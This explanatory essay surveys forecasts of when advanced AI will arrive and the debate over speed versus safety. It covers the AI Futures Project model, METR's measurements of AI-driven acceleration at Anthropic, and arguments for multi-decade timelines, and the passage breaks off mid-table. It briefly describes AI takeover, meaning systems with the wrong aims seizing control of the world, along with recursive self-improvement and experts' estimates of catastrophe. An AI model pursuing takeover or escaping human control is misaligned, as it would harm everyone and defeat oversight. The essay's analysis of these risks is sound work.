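# How soon advanced AI will arrive, and whether to put speed or safety first

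## The two disputes and how they are connected

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about when someone will succeed. Some expect it in 2027, others in the 2040s or later. A second dispute is about speed. Some people want companies to build and deploy such systems as fast as they can, for the sake of medicine, economic growth or an advantage over China. Others want to hold back until somebody knows how to keep the systems under control.

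Few people outside the field followed either dispute until 2026. That summer, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking their government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, all asked for strict limits on the same day at the end of November.

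The employees' letter involves both disputes. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* identifies three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would carry serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. The claims address separate questions about when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and how fast people should build and deploy it. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept the first two and still think a slowdown would do harm. In public argument people tend to confuse the three, so listeners may mistake a prediction that advanced AI is close for a call to pause.

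### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?* quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter in that the system must do better than people, but looser in that it must do so only at most work with economic value.

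The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. From the valley, hikers can see that they will walk into the cloud and later come out above it, and they can plan for both. But once they are in the mist, they can't say exactly when they entered it. The clear air above represents superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Ord thinks we have already reached the mist. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but he finds the point debatable.

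Two forecasts of "AGI" can differ by years even when the forecasters expect the same events, because they define the term differently. Ord's forecast is for what he calls transformative AI, meaning AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It may be fast (months) or slow (many years). People who expect a fast takeoff usually have in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI that can do AI research helps build a better AI researcher, which builds the next one sooner. A slow takeoff would give developers more chances to find mistakes in weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

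Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the core of the problem "steerability" and separates the question of whether anyone can steer a system at all from the question of where to steer it (Toner (2025), in her newsletter *Rising Tide*). In an AI takeover, AI systems would end up controlling the world against human wishes. This would require a system with both the wrong aims and the ability to achieve them, which is why people who worry about takeover care when very capable AI will arrive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among the dangers of AI (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

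### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It should give a probability for each year rather than a single date. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AI is 50% likely to have reached that level. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster thinks this is 10% likely to the year by which they think it is 90% likely, which leaves a 10% chance that it happens earlier and a 10% chance that it happens later.

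Ord works through a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term, and the last column adds up the shares.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
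|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

Kokotajlo's median year for arrival is 2030, when his cumulative probability passes 50%. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His forecast has a long right tail, with an 80% interval that runs from 2027, three years before the median, to some point after 2050, more than twenty years after it.

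The tail exists partly because advanced AI cannot arrive before today but can always arrive later. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project, the group to which Kokotajlo belongs, adds that growth in computing power and the number of human researchers will probably slow over time. If advanced AI has not arrived by then, each remaining step will take longer, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

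A single number cannot convey this range of possible dates. Ord points out that nearly everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five, even though the forecaster also thinks that next year and the 2050s are possible. The table supports saying both that there is a serious chance of such AI before 2029 and that it will more likely come after that, though the two statements sound like opposite opinions.

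Timelines can also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is far sooner than the forecast in the table, which was less than a year old.

### How "short" and "long" moved

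People in the field describe one another as having short or long timelines. These terms have no fixed meaning, and changes in how people use them have confused the argument about preparation. The account of this change that most people cite is Toner's April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, someone with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within a lifetime, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. Even that view needed defending, and Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. People with short timelines also argued that it would take years or decades to do the safety research, build international agreement about which systems were too dangerous, and secure the companies against theft, so the work should start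 at once. People with long timelines answered that there was no sign of very advanced AI arriving in the next 30 years or so, and that such preparation was a waste of time. Toner thinks the disagreement was perfectly sensible, whoever was right.

By 2025, both short and long timelines had become shorter. Amodei was saying that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre might come by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Many defenders of long timelines were now talking about 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is a standard example of someone with long timelines. The reference page *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* records a 2023 discussion in which his median for transformative AI was 2073. Ord now gives Erdil's median as 2045, for the full automation of remote work. The two definitions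 differ a little, but hardly enough to explain the 28-year change.

If the old short camp was right that 10 to 20 years is barely enough time to prepare, its argument now applies to people who think of themselves as sceptics. Someone who says today "I have long timelines, so there is no hurry" may be repeating a conclusion that an earlier camp reached because it expected advanced AI to be 30 years away.

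It is less clear how widely the shift extends. One reader replied to Toner that timelines had shortened among the people she knows in technology circles, and described a room of computational physicists who were asked in early 2025 whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed and said not in their lifetimes. Another reply cites a survey from that spring in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would lead to AGI. Both observations are more than a year and a half old, a long time in this field, but they do show that "the experts" in such accounts often means those who write about timelines.

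### How dangerous, and how fast

Estimates of the danger from advanced AI vary as much as predictions of when it will arrive. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. It also reports that President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

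The numbers measure different things. Williams's depends on what governments and companies do, and Hubinger's has a deadline. An estimate with a deadline depends partly on when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has to give a low chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, however deadly they think AGI will be. A person can also expect AGI soon without expecting it to kill everyone. Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI before the field had that name, thinks the technology is now close to human-level generality, but in Goertzel (2026), *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, he calls the thesis that building it would kill everyone extremely incorrect.

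The question of speed applies separately to building more powerful AI systems and to deploying existing ones. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people could still use today's chatbots as before. Some commentators want to slow development and speed up deployment. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece in Townhall, asks developers to stop racing towards self-improving AI and to spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving users, with disease as the first target. The Indian Express reported that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and, in the same post, called for AI's benefits to spread faster through countries and firms.

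On building, there are four main positions:

- Fast deployment: Trump, in September 2026, dismissed the need for guardrails on the industry and said, with China in mind, that "whoever wins with AI wins".
- Pacing: Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, while he regards a stop or a pause as both infeasible and undesirable (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).
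- A temporary pause: Susan Rice, who was national security adviser under President Obama, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI stays under human control, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).
- A lasting ban: Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of AI takeover, has demanded since 2023 that everyone abandon the attempt.

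These positions are not sharply separated. Rice's freeze would end only when a condition is met, so it could last for decades. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The answers combine freely

People's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive do not determine whether they put speed or safety first. Some who expect very capable AI soon favour speed because of what it could do for medicine. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory in the United States, expects AI to make all diseases treatable within ten years and thinks it may help reverse ageing within fifteen, and he wants far more computing power for this work (张, in *OpenAI访谈科学家*, an interview report from July 2026). On this view, waiting means more deaths, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other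 causes. The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, opposes a pause, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

Amodei shares the medical hope, on nearly the same timeline. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow AI development. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also grant the medical benefits. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, accepts that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence were safe, but denies that it would be safe.

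Lifland and colleagues expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They call for an industry-wide pause based on this forecast and two other claims, that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the recipe for it. Someone who accepted the 2027 forecast but rejected both claims could use it to argue for speed, because the cures AI could bring would also be close.

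People who expect advanced AI to arrive late also disagree about what to do now. The old long-timelines camp in Toner's essay wanted attention for the bias, surveillance and poor working conditions that less advanced systems were already causing, but thought it was too early for rules and research aimed at AGI. Ord draws the opposite conclusion about such work. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, so he takes seriously the chance that decades remain. He wants some people to use that time for work that takes a long time to produce results, such as foundational research, building new fields and training students. About ten years ago, his colleague Allan Dafoe told him of plans to found a field called AI governance. Ord did not know what the term meant, but hundreds of people now work in the field.

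People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about how fast to develop it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate on pausing AI, hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Every participant thought AI was dangerous and might threaten the whole world. They disagreed about what a pause was, whether governments could bring one about, and whether it would help or do harm. Many of them had signed that year's open letter asking for a six-month pause, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend that proposal.

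## How forecasts of a few years and of decades are made

People who expect advanced AI within a few years have usually extended a measured trend in AI performance to some threshold. Those who expect it to take decades have usually asked what else must change before AI that does well on tests can do the work people actually do. The AI Futures Project has published a detailed forecast of the first kind, whose settings anyone can change on its website. Ege Erdil made a well-known case of the second kind in 2025. So did Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, although they predict slow effects and give no date for AGI.

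### From task length to automated coding

The short forecast starts from data produced by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Most AI tests can't show a long-term trend, because each measures something different and models soon get nearly every question right. METR instead rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR put three sets of tasks on this scale, from programming steps that take a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time.

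METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, using METR's revised tasks. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, takes up a large share of spending on computing.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends this trend to a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. The model adjusts the trend in three ways. It slows the trend because investment, chip supply and electricity can't keep growing at today's rates. It speeds the trend up because AI already helps with AI research. It also has the horizon shoot up towards infinity at some point, because some future system will presumably beat people at tasks of any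 length. The forecasters run the model many times with different settings to get a spread of dates.

The forecast's endpoint is hard to set because nobody knows what time horizon would let a company dismiss its programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would. The measurements have also become less informative. Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its abilities. The tasks are also tidier than most work. A March 2026 check in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents had written and that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

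In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median settings were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Rising from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

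Each of those three numbers is a judgement. For present-day uplift, METR (2026) ran a trial in which newly recruited developers worked about 4% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true figure could be much higher, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between these. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead delays the forecast by only about a year, to 2029. A doubling time of ten months instead of five has a larger effect, delaying the Automated Coder to early 2030. The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

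A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In December 2025 the group calculated that leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the world economy's annual output, around the end of 2031. The group itself considers this somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. By August the three methods gave quite similar dates for the Automated Coder. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the same people hadn't chosen the threshold in all three.

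### From automated coding to superintelligence

Writing code is only part of AI research, so the second stage of the model covers research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding speeds up this stage, but a company's supply of computing power for experiments limits the gain. The model reaches its "superhuman AI researcher" milestone once an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher.

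After that, AI improves itself without human researchers, and the outcome depends on which of two effects is stronger. Ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more research effort. But each gain also improves the AI's research taste, so it learns more from every experiment. If the improvement in taste is stronger, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no extra computing power. If ideas get harder to find too quickly, the takeoff stalls until more chips are added. The simulations produce both outcomes. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after.

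There were hardly any measurements of this process when the group built the model. The group acknowledged that only some of the settings were based on data and that the rest were intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its dates. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight settings, which in February 2026 forecast 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa based it on the AI Futures model, so it is mainly a check on whether the original's added complexity changes the forecast, and a weaker check on the original's assumptions.

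### What moved the dates before November 2026

In the *AI 2027* storyline, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised it in April 2025, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Some of the storyline's authors expected a later year than the one in the title. Their model at the time gave Lifland a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone much like the Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model and kept a personal median of 2030.

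The table shows the two lead forecasters' later medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A different model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New evidence, and a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and uplift data |

The December revision moved the model's dates for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo said that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, but the group attributed more of the change to its improved model than to anything it had observed. Newspapers reported the revision as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea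 în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian story, said in its headline that the end would come later.

In April 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates, and this time events had more to do with it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new task set and three new models that kept up the faster trend. The forecasters cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Kokotajlo reduced the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one year, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That change is hard to classify, because a new model prompted it but it revised a guess about how capable an Automated Coder must be.

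The August update changed the methods considerably but the dates only slightly. It also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now accounted for the additional training run needed before a software improvement shows up in AI's abilities. The authors still disagreed about when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

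### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score.

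Ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that Anthropic's score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is roughly 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

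METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant. One researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, and that with AI it was worth trying several. Others handed agents ten ideas at once. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

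Employees reported far larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gives these reports very little weight because people answered quick Slack polls without much thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

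Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A published curve supports the figure of 1.9, but readers mostly have to trust METR for the 80%. METR itself said that readers must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

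The curve may also mislead. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, to messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR lists errors in the other direction as well. For example, there are signs that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world impact.

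Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives some independent support for a faster trend. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new type of model can steepen a curve without any feedback from AI research assistants, so the steepness alone can't establish that AI is speeding up its own development. The case for that claim depends on METR's interviews and on the evidence Anthropic removed.

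### The November revision

Only the acceleration caused by AI itself matters for the feedback loop, so Lifland and colleagues separated it out. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, with its August settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. When the group reproduced the *AI 2027* storyline in its model, the same speed-up came in about April 2027, five months later than it apparently did in reality.

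To make progress 1.7 times as fast, employees (or agents) presumably had to become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on experiments and training runs, which don't finish sooner when someone writes the code faster.

The forecasters then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
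| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

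The estimate based on research taste is July or September, depending on whether one allows for uncertainty in the settings. The index method gives December if one assumes that staff reports of their speed-up are accurate, and July if one assumes that AI had contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier and produced all of the speed-up since. A model by Davidson, who studies AI-driven growth, gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if software can keep improving itself without more hardware.

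The agreement between the methods is less impressive than the table suggests, since most of them draw on one company's figures for a short period, and two use the same staff surveys. The February date is the least reliable. To get it, the forecasters discarded nearly all the runs of a model that had just failed a test and kept the few that happened to match. In most of those runs, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which nobody has shown to be true. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They considered why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

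The straight-line method has the advantage of not depending on the 80% guess, because it needs only the faster pace, whatever caused it. But it assumes that a company whose models gain index points faster is also gaining research taste faster, even though the index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers and taste is largely judgement about questions without such answers.

The surprise would be much smaller at the low end of METR's own range. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

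Lifland and colleagues nevertheless settled on 2027 as the likely year, and METR's report moved many other people towards shorter timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a podcast in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi thought shorter timelines were right but some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

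### The case for decades

Erdil, whose median is 2045, explains his forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He rejects the assumption that the short forecast depends on most, that AI research can take off through software alone. Research also requires experiments, which need chips. Erdil therefore expects that adding automated researchers without adding chips won't speed up research proportionally, and that progress will stay tied to how fast companies can build hardware.

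The other part of Erdil's case is that AI still lacks several major abilities. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while things people do without thinking are often hard for them. In an interview that spring with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the computing power used for training had grown by roughly nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) during the deep-learning era, and that a major new ability, such as playing games or using language, had appeared for about every three orders of magnitude. The abilities still to come included carrying out long plans coherently and coping with unfamiliar situations.

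Training compute was then growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, three more orders of magnitude would take around five years, by which time the chips and electricity would be expensive even for a rich economy. Erdil's reasoning therefore gives perhaps one more major ability by about 2030, with the rest following at a slower pace. The 2045 date depends on a judgement about how much slower that pace will be, whereas the uplift method calculates May 2028 from three numbers. A reader who thought that only one ability was missing could accept the rest of the argument and forecast a date around 2030.

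In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor start with what happens after a method is invented. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products on it, and then people and organisations adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A research breakthrough does little to speed up that last step.

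Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. One example is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to American hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After experiences like that, hospitals have good reason to check the next product carefully, even if it does well in its developer's own tests. Even where adoption looks fast, people may not use the technology much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are now old, but it still matters whether people rely on a tool or have only tried it.

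They also argue that tacit knowledge limits what AI can learn from text. Much of what a lawyer or a factory manager knows has never been written down, and people learn it on the job. An AI would have to learn it there too, so organisations would first have to put it to work and tolerate its errors. GPT-4's high score on the bar exam was weak evidence of how well it could practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said in January 2026 that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require AI to have many more practical skills for handling the complexity of the real world, where inertia would delay any complete change in society.

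Some of this is compatible with the short forecast. The AI Futures Project is forecasting an event inside an AI company, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly describing hospitals, law firms and factories. An AI company could automate its own research in 2027 while most hospitals still used AI for taking notes. The two sides disagree about whether AI research faces the same bottlenecks, and whether superintelligence would have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world would still limit the pace. People who expect a fast takeoff think a sufficiently capable system could get around most of the obstacles.

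### How the two cases fare on recent evidence

METR's report is evidence against Erdil's first argument. His view implies that AI assistance should add little to the pace of progress while hardware limits the number of experiments, but METR attributes most of a doubling in that pace to AI assistance. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident about this. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

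The same report also offers weak evidence for Erdil's mechanism. If employees were anywhere near 12 times as productive but the company moved only twice as fast, most of the productivity gain didn't speed up the company. Shortages of computing power for experiments would produce such a gap, but so would exaggerated answers.

Anthropic has adopted AI very quickly in its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by the company's own measure, AI could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of its AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. So diffusion isn't always slow. But an AI company is about the easiest place for AI to spread, because the staff know the tools, the work is already on computers, and failed experiments don't harm patients. Anthropic also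 says that Claude has not reached full autonomy in any area it measured, and the work that still needs people may be the part that depends on tacit knowledge.

There is little evidence on that remaining part. Most benchmarks can't provide it because their tasks are well defined, self-contained and easily verified, as Understanding AI notes. According to Ifeng, the researchers METR interviewed described giving AI work with a fairly clear goal. It wrote the code for experiments, monitored them and took measurements that used to require a lot of extra effort.

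A superhuman AI researcher would also have to decide which idea to try next and, when an experiment failed, whether to look at it again or change direction. These decisions require research taste, and the straight-line method predicts that AI will match the best human researchers' taste in 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff were still using AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The short forecast therefore depends on research taste, which its evidence hardly covers, but this gap gives Erdil no particular reason to expect that advanced AI will take decades.

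Outside AI companies, METR measured a speed-up of about 4% among newly recruited open-source developers, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect than to what Anthropic's staff report. But the trial tested AI from late 2025 and probably missed many of the people whom AI helps most.

The 2027 forecasts place the decisive changes inside a few AI companies first, so a slow start in ordinary firms would be little evidence for or against them. A superhuman AI researcher would barely affect national productivity statistics in its first months, because nearly all of its work would go into building its successor.

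## Why informed researchers still disagree about the date

In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to take over coding at a leading company by mid-2028. A few weeks later, the median member of a large expert panel put AGI at 2050. Some of that 22-year gap is real disagreement about how AI will develop. The rest comes from differences in what each forecast was about, how the question was asked, and which statistic was used to summarize the forecast.

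### Different events with similar names

Kokotajlo's date was for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project says AI reaches this milestone when a company building AGI would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This test measures how much the company depends on AI, which isn't quite the same as whether AI can do everything the engineers do. A large farm might rather lose all its labourers than all its machinery, even though it would still need people to drive the tractors.

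The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a group it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's date was for something much broader than the AI Futures Project's milestone. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition of AGI that it used in April and May 2026. The AI must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A company that built a superhuman AI researcher and kept it for its own use would reach the AI Futures Project's milestone but not this one.

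The 2050 date is also conditional. It assumes that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which happens between 2050 and the experts' 75% point, 2065. The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, although this calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

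| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026, as Ord reports | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong | 2038 |
| Erdil, as Ord reports | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
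| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defined it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could accept several of these dates at once. AI might write all of one company's code in 2028, while other firms might take until 2045 to automate the last remote job. But Erdil also thinks a chip shortage will hold back AI research, so the definitions explain only part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo.

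Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks people often weaken the definition of AGI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a milder version of it. A small survey from October 2026 suggests how mild that version can be. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said such AI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have said that a breakthrough was needed and also that such AI already existed or would within five years.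 They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or they may have had different ideas of AGI in mind for the two questions.

### Tasks or occupations

The wording of a question can move the answer by decades even when the event is nearly the same. The best-known example comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace has led since 2016 at AI Impacts, a research project. AI Impacts asks some participants when unaided AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply, according to the definitions on its wiki.

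In each of the last three rounds, the date for occupations was more than 50 years later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because machines that could do every task could do all the tasks in any occupation. The table gives the year by which the respondents' combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
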